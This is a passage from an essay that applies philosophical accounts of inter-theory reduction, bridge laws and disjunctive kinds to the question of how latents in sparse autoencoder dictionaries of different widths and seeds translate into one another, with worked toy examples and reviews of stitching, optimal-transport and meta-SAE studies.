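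Philosophers and physicists typically use "reduction" in opposite senses, an observation that Rosaler's *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2013) credits to Thomas Nickles, a philosopher who distinguished two concepts of reduction in 1973. In the philosophers' sense, the less encompassing theory reduces to the more encompassing one, as Newtonian mechanics does to special relativity. In the physicists' sense, special relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics at low speeds, much as the fraction 6/4 reduces to 3/2.

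For the base64 latents, a philosopher would ask whether the broad latent reduces to the narrow ones, while a physicist would ask whether the narrow ones reduce to the broad one when some difference between them becomes negligible. The physicists' sense hardly applies to separately trained dictionaries, because no quantity turns the wide one gradually into the narrow one. Training at a smaller width produces a new set of latents rather than a limit of the old set. Rosaler is sceptical of limits even in physics, where he notes that letting Planck's constant go to zero in Schrödinger's equation yields nonsense rather than classical mechanics.

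In the philosophers' sense of reduction, accuracy is one way to choose a direction. Rosaler requires the low-level model to be more accurate wherever the two models diverge. By that standard the wide dictionary is the low-level one, since it has the smaller reconstruction error. The bound on $T$ supports the same choice. For the narrowest and widest of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the square root of the ratio of their mean squared errors is about 1.5. For encoder rows of equal norm, the bound on the typical error is therefore about 1.5 times as large when translating from the narrow dictionary to the wide one as in the opposite direction. This asymmetry is modest, and it concerns how much each dictionary retains, so it doesn't make the wide dictionary's latents more basic. If some of them are compounds like "blue square", the narrow dictionary has the simpler parts despite being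 less accurate.

Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed lack even this asymmetry. Their errors should be nearly equal, so each will translate into the other about equally well. The relation between them, if any, is more likely to be *theoretical equivalence*. Clark Glymour argued in 1970 that equivalent theories must be translatable into each other by definitions, as well as agree with the same evidence. W. V. Quine proposed in 1975 that two formulations express one theory if they agree empirically and reinterpreting the predicates of one makes it logically equivalent to the other. Later work refined the idea into *definitional equivalence*, which Butterfield and Gomes describe as each theory being a definitional extension of the other.

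We can test whether two dictionaries are equivalent by translating a code from $B$ to $A$ and back, then comparing it with the original. If both dictionaries use ReLU, decode-then-encode maps return latent $k$ of $B$ with an error of at most $\lVert \mathbf{w}'_k \rVert (\varepsilon_B + \delta)$, where $\mathbf{w}'_k$ is the latent's encoder row and $\delta$ is again $A$'s error on $B$'s reconstructions. Any two good ReLU dictionaries will therefore look roughly equivalent, which again raises the worry that translation is too easy to achieve. In a close parallel from philosophy, Butterfield and Gomes report a result by Laurenz Hudetz that Euclidean geometry and the Minkowski geometry of special relativity, both in four dimensions, can be formalised as definitional extensions of each other. We normally take the two to contradict each other, but they come out as equivalent because each can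 be built from the theory of the real line, so each contains what is needed to construct the other. Two accurate dictionaries are in a similar position, since each contains nearly enough information to rebuild the activation vector.

This suggests a third arrangement, in which both dictionaries reduce to the activations and neither reduces to the other. Similarly, a ball's centre of mass and its temperature are both functions of the state of its molecules, but neither is a function of the other. The bridge laws from activations to latents are exact, because the encoder defines each latent as a function of $\mathbf{x}$. Given the network's weights and a body of text, a researcher can compute every reconstruction error, every rate of co-activation, the effect of every removal and the strength of every link in a circuit. All the candidate laws therefore follow, without the errors that accumulate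 in a translation from $B$ to $A$.

This derivation explains little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers already know everything about a network at the level of its weights and still don't understand how it works. The derivation also applies equally to random and useful latents, since both are functions of the activations, and some intermediate description, such as a set of atomic features, might explain more. But it does explain why $T$ exists for every pair of dictionaries. Rosaler allows reductions to form chains in which every bridge function leads from a lower-level description to a higher one. $T$ instead goes down from $B$'s code to an approximate activation vector, then up to $A$'s code. The downward step works only because training made $B$'s code nearly reversible. $T$ therefore connects the two dictionaries through their common base, and reducing one to the other requires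 a further fact, such as a short bridge law between their latents that still holds when someone intervenes on the network.

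## Can one latent correspond to many, and many to many, in a reduction?

The simplest bridge laws pair one term with one term. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Millikan gives an example from cooking: baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists can derive this law once they identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, the sour taste with the presence of H⁺ ions, and the gas in the bubbles with CO₂.

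The base64 latent has three partners, and some latents share partners with others. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether bridge laws of this kind can support a reduction. For dictionaries, we first have to solve the practical problem of finding out which latents belong together.

### Swapping groups of latents

Leask and colleagues look for such groups with a procedure they call SAE stitching, which builds hybrid dictionaries from the latents of a narrow SAE and a wide one. Write $a_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ for the activations and directions of the narrow dictionary, and $z_k$ and $\mathbf{e}_k$ for those of the wide one. A hybrid that contains the narrow latents in a set $J$ and the wide latents in a set $K$ reconstructs an activation vector as

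$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j\in J} a_j\mathbf{d}_j + \sum_{k\in K} z_k\mathbf{e}_k + \mathbf{b} ,$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ averages the two decoder biases in proportion to the number of latents from each side. Every latent keeps its own encoder, so it fires on the same inputs as before.

The procedure starts by linking every pair of narrow and wide latents whose cosine exceeds the threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 Small). It adds wide latents without a link directly to the narrow dictionary. Two linked latents belong to the same group if a chain of links connects them. For each group, the researchers then replace all the narrow latents with all the wide ones and measure the reconstruction error and the average number of active latents.

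They swap because adding a linked latent would often count the same information twice. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the same project, Bussmann and Leask added each latent of the width-1,536 dictionary to the width-768 one separately. Of the 879 linked latents, 598 made the reconstruction worse. The other 281 improved it, so nearly a third of the linked latents still supplied something that the narrow dictionary lacked. Bussmann and Leask describe their choice of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary, and these results support that description.

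Leask and colleagues move step by step from width 768 to width 12,288 through additions and swaps. They report that swaps reduce the error on average, but they write in one figure caption that swaps generally raise it, and Bussmann and Leask also found that most individual swaps raise it. Both could be true if a minority of swaps reduce the error by a lot. The sources agree more clearly that almost every swap increases sparsity by lowering the number of active latents.

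If a swap were an exact translation, both sides of the group would contribute the same vector on every input:

$$\sum_{j\in J} a_j\mathbf{d}_j = \sum_{k\in K} z_k\mathbf{e}_k .$$

Claims about removing the whole group would then carry over, as they do for a single latent and its counterparts. But the equation implies nothing about individual members of $J$, and it becomes less informative as the group grows. If $J$ and $K$ are the whole dictionaries, it means only that the two dictionaries reconstruct the same vectors, up to their biases.

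Some groups have one narrow latent and several wide ones, as we should expect from feature splitting. Leask and colleagues also found wide latents that link to several narrow ones, which they interpret as compositions or interpolations. They don't report how many of these wide latents they found. A single group can therefore contain several narrow latents and several wide ones.

Days of the week make a good example of a split. In a reply to a comment on their post, Bussmann and Leask report one weekday latent at width 768, and at width 49,152 separate latents for single days along with some that respond to several days. The weekday direction lies close to the mean of the single-day directions. How well a mean matches its members depends on how alike they are. If $n$ unit directions all have cosine $r$ with one another, their mean has a cosine of

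$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}$$

with each of them. For seven days, this exceeds 0.7 only if $r$ is above about 0.4. A wide dictionary whose day latents were less alike than that could split the weekday latent perfectly well, and stitching would find no link.

A commenter on the post suggested checking whether the narrower latents fire together. If they rarely do, they are alternatives, like the days. If they often do, they may be components that combine, like the red, green and blue in a screen's colours, and "one or another of these" would be a poor definition of the broad latent.

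### Three colours and three shapes

We can work out a many-to-many translation completely for the imaginary network with three colours and three shapes. One dictionary has six simple latents, with activations $u_i$ for the colours and $v_j$ for the shapes. The other has nine combined latents, with activations $q_{ij}$. Each object in view adds 1 to the activation of every latent that describes it.

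Translating from nine latents to six only requires addition:

$$u_i = \sum_j q_{ij} , \qquad v_j = \sum_i q_{ij} .$$

"Blue" is the sum of "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". The rule works for any number of objects.

In the other direction, "blue square" is active when "blue" and "square" both are, so a researcher might use the rule $q_{ij} = u_i v_j$. This is exact when the scene contains one object. Suppose instead that it contains a blue square and a red circle. The simple code then has "blue", "red", "square" and "circle" all at 1. A scene with a blue circle and a red square has the same simple code, so the product rule turns on all four combinations for both scenes. No other rule can distinguish the two scenes from that code either. There are 36 possible scenes containing two different coloured shapes. In 18 of them the objects share a colour or a shape, and the simple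 code identifies the scene. For instance, a blue square and a blue circle give "blue" at 2. The other 18 scenes form nine groups of two, and the scenes in each group have the same simple code.

So the nine-latent code translates exactly into the six-latent code, but translating back requires restricting the scenes. In Rosaler's terms, the nine-latent code is the low-level state and the six-latent code is the high-level one, even though the six latents look like the simpler parts.

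This argument treats the codes as descriptions of scenes, but an SAE has access only to the activation vector. Let $\mathbf{c}_i$ and $\mathbf{s}_j$ be the directions of the simple latents, all perpendicular and of length 1, and suppose that each combined direction is just a sum, $\mathbf{p}_{ij} = \mathbf{c}_i + \mathbf{s}_j$. Both of the confusable scenes then produce the vector

$$\mathbf{c}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{c}_{\text{red}} + \mathbf{s}_{\text{square}} + \mathbf{s}_{\text{circle}} ,$$

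and no encoder can separate them. The nine-latent SAE could reconstruct this vector perfectly with the correct pair of latents, with the wrong pair, or with all four at half strength. Its code is more informative than the simple one only if the network itself records which colour goes with which shape, for example by giving blue squares a direction of their own on top of the sum. In that case the six-latent dictionary would have a reconstruction error on blue squares, and a researcher could look for it.

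The sums cause a further problem for anyone who has only the nine combined directions. All nine are perpendicular to $\sum_i \mathbf{c}_i - \sum_j \mathbf{s}_j$, so they span five dimensions, one fewer than the six simple directions. They also leave the simple directions undetermined, because for any vector $\mathbf{t}$,

$$(\mathbf{c}_i + \mathbf{t}) + (\mathbf{s}_j - \mathbf{t}) = \mathbf{c}_i + \mathbf{s}_j .$$

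When $\mathbf{t} = \tfrac13\bigl(\sum_j \mathbf{s}_j - \sum_i \mathbf{c}_i\bigr)$, the shifted directions are also perpendicular and of length 1, so requiring the simple directions to have these properties doesn't rule out the shift.

The nine directions do determine the *differences* between colours. Subtracting "red square" from "blue square" gives $\mathbf{c}_{\text{blue}} - \mathbf{c}_{\text{red}}$, and subtracting "red circle" from "blue circle" gives the same vector. A claim about what happens when a blue object turns red therefore translates exactly into the nine-latent vocabulary, but a claim about removing "blue" while leaving the shape alone does not, because the size and direction of that change depend on $\mathbf{t}$. Claims about removal were the best candidates for laws of a dictionary, so the translation has a serious gap even though it looked exact.

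Stitching handles the example badly. Each combined latent's similarity to its colour latent and to its shape latent is just above the 0.7 threshold, so all fifteen latents form a single group, and the only possible swap replaces one whole dictionary with the other. At a threshold of 0.71, no latents are linked.

### Fodor on disjunctive bridge laws

The definition of "blue" as "blue circle, blue square or blue triangle" is a disjunction, the form central to Fodor's case against reduction in *Special Sciences* (1974). His opponents held that every law of a special science, such as economics or psychology, should reduce to a law of physics through bridge laws that pair each term in the special-science law with a single physical term.

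Fodor's example is Gresham's law, usually put as "bad money drives out good". He accepts that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. Any physical description that covered them all would have to be a long disjunction. With $S$ for "is a monetary exchange" and $P_1, \dots, P_n$ for the physical descriptions, the bridge law would be

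$$Sx \leftrightarrow P_1x \lor P_2x \lor \dots \lor P_nx .$$

Such a statement may be true, but Fodor denies that it is a law, because laws connect natural kinds, roughly the classifications that figure in a science's own laws, and a disjunction of kinds need not be a kind. He thinks it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but not that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat. A bridge law would also have to cover every monetary exchange that *could* occur, which a list of actual exchanges can't do.

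When the argument is applied to feature splitting, its strength depends on how much the narrow latents differ. Fodor's wampum and cheques have nothing interesting in common physically, but three base64 latents may have nearly the same direction, and then "has a large component along that direction" describes what they share without a disjunction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example closer to Fodor's, in which a latent for punctuation marks may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, which may be the category that matters to the model's behaviour. If so, the wide dictionary has no term for the kind that the generalisation is about.

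Fodor's account also allows for exceptions to higher-level laws. Suppose an active punctuation latent usually makes the model expect a capital letter. In the wide dictionary, we might find that periods and question marks have this effect but commas don't. The rough law about punctuation then has exceptions, which the more detailed vocabulary explains using laws that have none. For Fodor, reduction is meant to explain how events come to conform to the higher-level law, and that doesn't require a matching kind for every term. A researcher could accept this kind of explanation for a split latent whether or not the disjunction counts as a law.

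In 1992 Jaegwon Kim turned the argument around, objecting that if the physical realisations of a property have nothing relevant in common, the property isn't projectable, meaning that observing some instances gives no reason to expect the same of others. Fodor replied in 1997 that Kim was in effect asking why there is anything except physics, a question Fodor thought impossible to answer. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds that Fodor wavers over whether the special sciences are independent of physics in themselves or only as far as our knowledge goes. A later paper, also titled *Why is there anything except physics?*, reads Loewer as concluding that we can have all the explanation and confirmation we need without independent special-science laws.

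Researchers can measure projectability for latents. They can remove the broad base64 latent on strings of letters and test whether the effect on the output predicts the effect of removing it on digits. If it does, the disjunction behaves like a kind even though it is written as a disjunction; otherwise, the broad latent is a convenient label for several different things.

Kim proposed that reductions can be local. Pain might reduce to one neural state in humans and to another in octopuses, with a separate bridge law for each. A split latent fits this pattern easily. The broad latent reduces to the letters latent where the letters latent is active, and to the digits latent where the digits latent is active. The product rule for coloured shapes is also local, in a looser sense, because it holds for scenes with one object. Local laws are enough to predict what the broad latent does in each case,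 but they don't explain why one latent covers all three.

In 1999, Elliott Sober questioned the claims that disjunctive statements can never be laws and that higher-level explanations are objectively better. A micro-level explanation gives more detail and a macro-level one covers more cases, so which is better depends on what the enquirer wants. On this view, a derivation through three narrow latents is a longer but perfectly good explanation of what the broad latent does.

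Conjunctions may cause more trouble in practice than the disjunctions Fodor worried about. In an exact split, only one of the narrow latents fires on a given token, so removing the whole group at that token is the same as removing that one latent, and laws about single removals are enough. "Blue" and "square" fire together, so deriving the effect of removing "blue square" requires a law about joint removals. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests whether the effects of single latents add up in such cases, by removing or keeping subsets of latents while holding the rest of the activation fixed. A split also requires a law about joint removals if someone removes latents at many tokens at once, because later layers combine information across positions.

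### Genes and many-to-many relations

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1974 that the terms of Mendelian and molecular genetics are related many-to-many. A single Mendelian term, such as "dominant", can cover several molecular mechanisms. Hull thought this complicated reduction. He considered the reverse relation fatal to reduction, because if one type of molecular mechanism can produce phenomena described by different Mendelian terms, no rule leads from the molecular description to the Mendelian one.

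In dictionaries too, several low-level states can translate into one high-level state without a problem, as three kinds of blue object all translate into "blue". But if one low-level state translates into two high-level states, there is no bridge function. Whether that happens depends on how much of the code one translates. The latent "blue" alone doesn't determine whether "blue circle" or "blue square" is active, but with one object in view the full six-latent code does. A defender of reduction can similarly argue that a molecular mechanism and its context may together determine the Mendelian description, even if the mechanism alone doesn't. With two objects in view, even the full code doesn't determine which high-level latents are active, so Hull's objection holds.

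Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and All That*, argues in more detail that three requirements for reducing classical genetics are missing: general laws about the transmission of genes, bridge principles connecting its vocabulary to molecular biology, and derivations that explain the laws. On the laws, he observes that classical geneticists after Mendel relied mostly on a technique of tracing how chromosomes behave in each case and working out the consequences.

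Kitcher considers bridge principles of the form "$x$ is a gene if and only if $Mx$", where $M$ is a molecular description. Length doesn't distinguish genes from other DNA, because genes vary in length and, for any length, some stretches of DNA aren't genes. Neither do the codons that start and stop transcription, because cells don't transcribe every gene. Kitcher also rejects listing the structure of every gene that has ever existed, because laws apply to cases that could have occurred but didn't, and the list would omit genes that could have arisen. Weaker conditions such as "made of DNA or RNA" are true of every gene but also of many other things.

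A dictionary is in a better position here because its vocabulary is finite and fixed. The definition "the letters latent, the digits latent or the encoded-ASCII latent is active" applies even to text that nobody has written yet. It fails if the broad latent fires on some new text and none of the three does, and a researcher can look for such text. Kitcher's objection still applies to claims about dictionaries in general. A wide SAE retrained with another seed may divide base64 text differently, so a law about *any* dictionary of that width would need an open-ended list of latents.

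Kitcher's third complaint is that a molecular derivation of Mendel's second law would hide what explains it. In a corrected version of the law, genes on nonhomologous chromosomes pass independently to an organism's egg or sperm cells. This happens because chromosomes pair up and then separate, each pair independently of the others. Many kinds of forces could pair things and pull them apart, so these processes don't form a single molecular kind. According to *Reduction and instrumentalism in genetics* (1992), Alexander Rosenberg responded that Kitcher had shown reduction to be impossible only because of our intellectual limits. Kitcher had already denied this, arguing that a mind that could follow every molecular detail would still miss the fact that any process of pairing and separation gives the same result.

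Suppose that the network with colours and shapes treats all blue objects alike. In the nine-latent dictionary, that generalisation becomes three claims, one for each shape, and a researcher couldn't tell from the list of latents that shape is irrelevant. But the step from red to blue is the same vector for all three shapes, so the researcher could find the colours in the geometry of the nine directions without having seen the six-latent dictionary. The analogy with Kitcher's chromosomes fails here, because he argues that the processes have no common molecular feature to find.

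C. Kenneth Waters replied to the antireductionists in 1990. He argued that classical geneticists explained differences in a trait by differences in a gene, and that molecular biologists can identify the responsible differences in DNA. He also thought that molecular accounts of processes such as the exchange of segments between chromosomes deepen the classical explanations. His emphasis on differences suits composed latents particularly well. Although the nine combined directions don't determine what "blue" is, they determine the difference between blue and red, which is enough for a reduction that needs only differences.

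### Correspondence by degrees

A threshold forces a yes-or-no answer on every pair of latents. Suvorikova and colleagues instead calculate how much of each latent corresponds to each latent in the other dictionary. They give every latent a weight proportional to its activation energy, so that the weights $\alpha_j$ in one dictionary and $\beta_k$ in the other each sum to 1. A *transport plan* is a table of nonnegative numbers $P_{jk}$ that assigns the weight of one dictionary to the latents of the other:

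$$\sum_k P_{jk} = \alpha_j , \qquad \sum_j P_{jk} = \beta_k .$$

Many tables satisfy these constraints. The method looks for one with a low total cost $\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk}$, where

$$c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho_{jk}) , \qquad \rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}} .$$

The activation similarity $\rho_{jk}$ is 1 if two latents always fire in proportion and 0 if they never fire together. A penalty with coefficient $\varepsilon$ favours plans that spread the weight and makes the solution unique. The fraction $P_{jk}/\alpha_j$ is the share of latent $j$ that goes to latent $k$. Because the columns also have fixed totals, one latent can't be the complete counterpart of many others, though it can under cosine matching.

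In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of an exact split, the broad latent and its parts have the same direction, and on every input where the broad latent fires, exactly one part fires, with the same strength. Let the parts have energies $m_1, m_2, \dots$ that add up to the energy $m$ of the broad latent. Since the broad latent equals part $i$ wherever part $i$ is active, $\mathbb{E}[a z_i] = m_i$, and therefore

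$$\rho_i = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}} .$$

Suppose that the energy of the base64 latent divides into shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Part | Share of energy | Cosine of directions | Activation similarity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Digits | 0.3 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Encoded ASCII | 0.2 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.11 |

A cut-off of 0.7 on activation similarity would miss two of the three parts, even though the split is exact. A part needs more than 49% of the energy to pass, so at most two parts of any exact split can pass. Leask and colleagues apply their cut-off to directions instead, and would find all three parts.

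The plan correctly assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the broad latent to its parts, but if these four latents are the only ones in the calculation, the totals allow no other answer, whatever the costs. In a full dictionary, the same weight could go to other latents, and Suvorikova and colleagues caution that the interpretation relies on the restricted problem. The costs also don't reliably show whether anything is lost. The average cost of this split is 0.79, compared with 0 for identical latents and 2 for latents that never fire together, even though the three narrow activations add up exactly to the broad one. A plan compares latents pair by pair, so its cost doesn't reflect the match between the broad latent and the sum of the three.

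The plan also doesn't show how the parts of a translation combine. In the coloured shapes example, if the nine kinds of object are equally common and appear one at a time, the plan sends a third of "blue" to each blue shape. In the other direction, it sends half of "blue square" to "blue" and half to "square". The thirds stand for an "or" and the halves for an "and", but the table shows both only as fractions, so a researcher has to find out separately how the parts combine before writing down the bridge law.

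Absorption gives a less regular table. *A is for Absorption* (2024) produces the effect in a toy model with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. If the features occur independently, the SAE recovers them perfectly. If one feature occurs only when another does, the SAE saves a latent by using a single one for both.

Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for words that begin with S and a specific latent for "short". The text contains 100 S-words, 20 of which are "short", and both latents fire at strength 1 whenever they apply. Their total energies are 100 and 20, respectively. In another dictionary, the general latent stays off for "short", and a new, absorbing latent represents both properties there. Its direction is the sum of the two old directions scaled to length 1, so it fires at $\sqrt2$. The general latent now has energy 80 and the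 absorbing latent has $20 \times 2 = 40$, so the total is still 120.

| | General latent, off for "short" | Absorbing latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latent | 80 (similarity 0.89) | 20 (similarity 0.45) | 100 |
| Latent for "short" | 0 (similarity 0) | 20 (similarity 1) | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 120 |

The entries are the optimal plan when $\varepsilon$ is close to zero. Four-fifths of the general latent goes to its obvious counterpart and one-fifth to the absorbing latent. That fifth is the size of the exception, so someone who equated the two general latents would be wrong about 20 of every 100 S-words. The fraction doesn't identify those words, so the researcher has to go back to the text to find them.

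This example may also help explain why so many individual swaps make reconstruction worse. If the general and specific latents are equally strong on "short", the absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.707 with both, all four latents form one group, and swapping the whole group preserves the reconstruction exactly. If the general latent is only half as strong as the specific one, its cosine with the absorbing latent falls to 0.45, and stitching at a threshold of 0.7 finds two pairs. Swapping only the general latents then loses the begins-with-S contribution on "short", and swapping only the other pair counts it twice.

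Real dictionaries are less tidy than either model. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs of width 64 on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model for children's stories, and compared two that differed in their random seed. Each has a latent that responds most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, with $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the plan assigns 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight.

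Nearly all of the smaller latent's weight goes to one partner, the larger latent. The two percentages are weaker evidence than they seem that the smaller latent is part of the larger one, because they are the same table entry divided by two different totals. Their ratio implies that the smaller latent has about 55.5% of the larger one's weight, so the second percentage could not have been higher than that. Suvorikova and colleagues add that such fractions don't establish that two latents mean the same thing or have equal effects on the model's output.

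The fractions also depend on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues compared the fractions for stories about animals with those for stories about families, and rejected equality in 91 of 120 tests after correcting for the number of tests. If the transport plan were the bridge law, each topic would need its own law, which is even more local than Kim's reductions. But the fractions can change while the underlying relation stays the same. If digits became more common in base64 text, the shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would shift, but the broad latent would still be exactly the sum of its three parts. That equation is therefore a better candidate for a law than the fractions, and a transport plan is most useful for suggesting which latents to include in the equation.

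## How much loss can a reduction tolerate?

In the last example, the broad base64 latent was exactly the sum of three narrower ones, but maps between trained dictionaries leave a remainder. Nagel's derivability condition therefore seems to disqualify these maps as reductions, since a conclusion either follows from its premises or doesn't. It would also disqualify many reductions that physicists accept.

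Nagel's own example of a homogeneous reduction is that of Galileo's law of falling bodies to Newton's theory of gravity. Galileo's law gives a falling body a constant acceleration, while Newton's theory implies that the acceleration grows as the body gets closer to the earth's centre. Over a fall of 100 metres it grows by about 0.003%, which Galileo could not have noticed, but the two accounts still contradict each other. As Paul Feyerabend pointed out against Nagel in 1962, true premises from Newton can't entail a false law.

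Thermodynamics has the same problem. Under its Second Law, an isolated gas that fills a box cannot gather in the left half again, but the laws of mechanics allow any motion to run backwards. Frigg explains that physicists hope to derive at most a probabilistic substitute: if the entropy is now far below its maximum, it is highly likely to be no lower at any later time. The substitute allows very rare exceptions. If each of $N$ molecules is equally likely to be in either half of the box, independently of the others, the chance of finding all of them on the left is $2^{-N}$. That is about one in a thousand for ten molecules and $8 \times 10^{-31}$ for a hundred.

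### Schaffner's corrected theory

Kenneth Schaffner's *Approaches to Reduction* (1967) accepts that the old theory doesn't follow from the new one, and asks for the derivation of a corrected version instead:

$$T_{\text{new}} + \text{bridge laws} \;\vdash\; T^{*}_{\text{old}} , \qquad T^{*}_{\text{old}} \approx T_{\text{old}} .$$

Only the left-hand relation is a deduction. The corrected theory $T^{*}_{\text{old}}$ has to be strongly analogous to the old one and predict more accurately in nearly all cases. It should also indicate why the old theory was wrong and why it worked as well as it did. In Galileo's case, the corrected law makes acceleration depend on distance from the earth's centre, and the original worked because that distance hardly changes when someone drops a stone from a tower.

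Reduction would be far too easy without the requirement of analogy. The chemistry of oxygen predicts the results of combustion much better than the phlogiston theory did, but few people would say that it reduces the phlogiston theory, because it has nothing that behaves like phlogiston. A common objection is that "strongly analogous" is too vague to draw this line, since Schaffner gives neither a measure of analogy nor a cut-off.

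Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann defend a version of Schaffner's model that separates the steps of a reduction. Auxiliary assumptions, such as that molecules interact only by collision, first yield a special case of the new theory, stated in that theory's vocabulary. Bridge laws turn this special case into a corrected version of the old theory, which is then compared with the original. They answer the charge of vagueness by saying, roughly, that the corrected theory should keep the old theory's essential terms and be at least as accurate, and that any further standard depends on the science in question.

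That answer is reasonable for physics, where practitioners mostly agree on which approximations are acceptable. It helps less with dictionaries, because interpretability researchers have no settled practice to appeal to, and their cosine thresholds are judgements about what counts as similar enough. A criterion that doesn't depend on such judgements would be more useful.

### An error that shrinks on demand

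Physicists are comfortable with inexact reductions largely because they can control the error. In special relativity, the momentum of a body with mass $m$ and speed $v$ is

$$p = \gamma m v , \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}} = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\frac{v^2}{c^2} + \frac{3}{8}\frac{v^4}{c^4} + \dots ,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Newton's formula is $p = mv$, so it is off by the factor $\gamma$. At half the speed of light the relativistic value is 15% higher than Newton's, at a tenth of it 0.5%, and at a hundredth 0.005%. Anyone who wants a smaller error can get one by considering slower bodies. Relativity also yields the size of the error for every speed, before anyone has measured it.

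Dictionary width may be a similar parameter. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 series, the reconstruction error falls every time the width doubles, but the reductions shrink from 18% of the error at the first doubling to 6% at the last. If the error were approaching zero as a power of the width, every doubling would remove the same share, so these figures suggest a floor somewhat above zero. Some floor is expected, because perfect reconstruction doesn't minimize a training loss that includes a sparsity penalty.

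A more basic difference is that width is a property of the dictionary, so changing it replaces one of the two theories being compared, whereas a moving body's speed can vary without changing either theory. Between widths 768 and 1,536, 43% of the wider dictionary's latents are unmatched, compared with about 6% for two dictionaries of equal width, so most of the turnover comes from the change in width.

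It is possible to train dictionaries so that the vocabulary survives. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train a nested series all at once. The loss, apart from an auxiliary term, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. For Gemma 2 2B the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ run from 2,048 to 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to manage without the rest, and they keep their directions and activations when the later ones join them. Here width really does work like a dial on a fixed vocabulary. The cost is small: with 40 active latents on average, the full dictionary explains 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for an ordinary dictionary. But reducing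 the narrow dictionary to the wide one is now trivial, because every term of the first already occurs in the second. It's a homogeneous reduction in Nagel's sense, and the training objective put it there. It doesn't help anyone who has two dictionaries that were trained separately.

The sparsity penalty is another setting that might play the part of $v/c$. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its members. Each member has the direction $\mathbf{v} + \alpha\mathbf{r}_i$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is common to the family and $\mathbf{r}_i$ is peculiar to the member. Suppose that $k$ members are present and every active latent costs $\lambda$. Using one latent per member reconstructs the vector perfectly and costs $\lambda k$. Using a single latent for the family costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The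 family latent is cheaper once

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

When $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, for example, the switch happens at $\lambda = 0.5$ for two members and at about 0.31 for five. Zhang and colleagues call the switch absorption, but here the general latent displaces the specific ones, which is the opposite of what happens with "short".

The evidence for this formula is mixed. In all 30 synthetic settings the switch came within 6% of the predicted value, but that test compared the loss under the two strategies directly and so mostly checked the algebra. SAEs trained on synthetic data matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. For a real SAE, trained on the small language model Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues preregistered a correlation of −0.6 or lower across 50 word families. The result was +0.41, mostly an effect of family size. They then devised a new statistic based on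 the SAE's directions, froze it, and applied it to new families, where it gave −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Because they froze the statistic first, this is fair evidence that the threshold is related to how dictionaries are organised. But the penalty has the same defect as width, since crossing the threshold replaces the names of the fruits with the word "fruit" and no error gradually disappears.

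A closer parallel to speed would be a quantity that varies from input to input while both dictionaries stay fixed, such as the reducing dictionary's reconstruction error. With ReLU latents, the error bound for decode-then-encode translation shrinks as the reconstruction error does. However, the bound only limits how large the translation error can be, while $\gamma$ gives the error itself. A researcher also can't count on making the reconstruction error as small as needed, because there may be no inputs of interest on which it is close to zero.

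### How much of "Einstein" is in the parts

Leask and colleagues' experiment with meta-SAEs is a good test of how a large, uncontrolled loss affects a claim of reduction. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE. They trained one to rebuild each direction in the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents from 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction. Since 49,152 vectors is a very small training set, they went through it 2,000 times.

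The decomposition gives each latent a kind of definition. A latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A rugby latent decomposes into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system decomposes into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and, less obviously, Californian cities.

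This bears on translation between ordinary dictionaries because the meta-latents resemble the latents of a narrow SAE trained directly on the network's activations, in particular one with 3,072 latents. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from a narrow SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. So "Einstein" in the wide dictionary translates approximately into a few terms from a narrow one.

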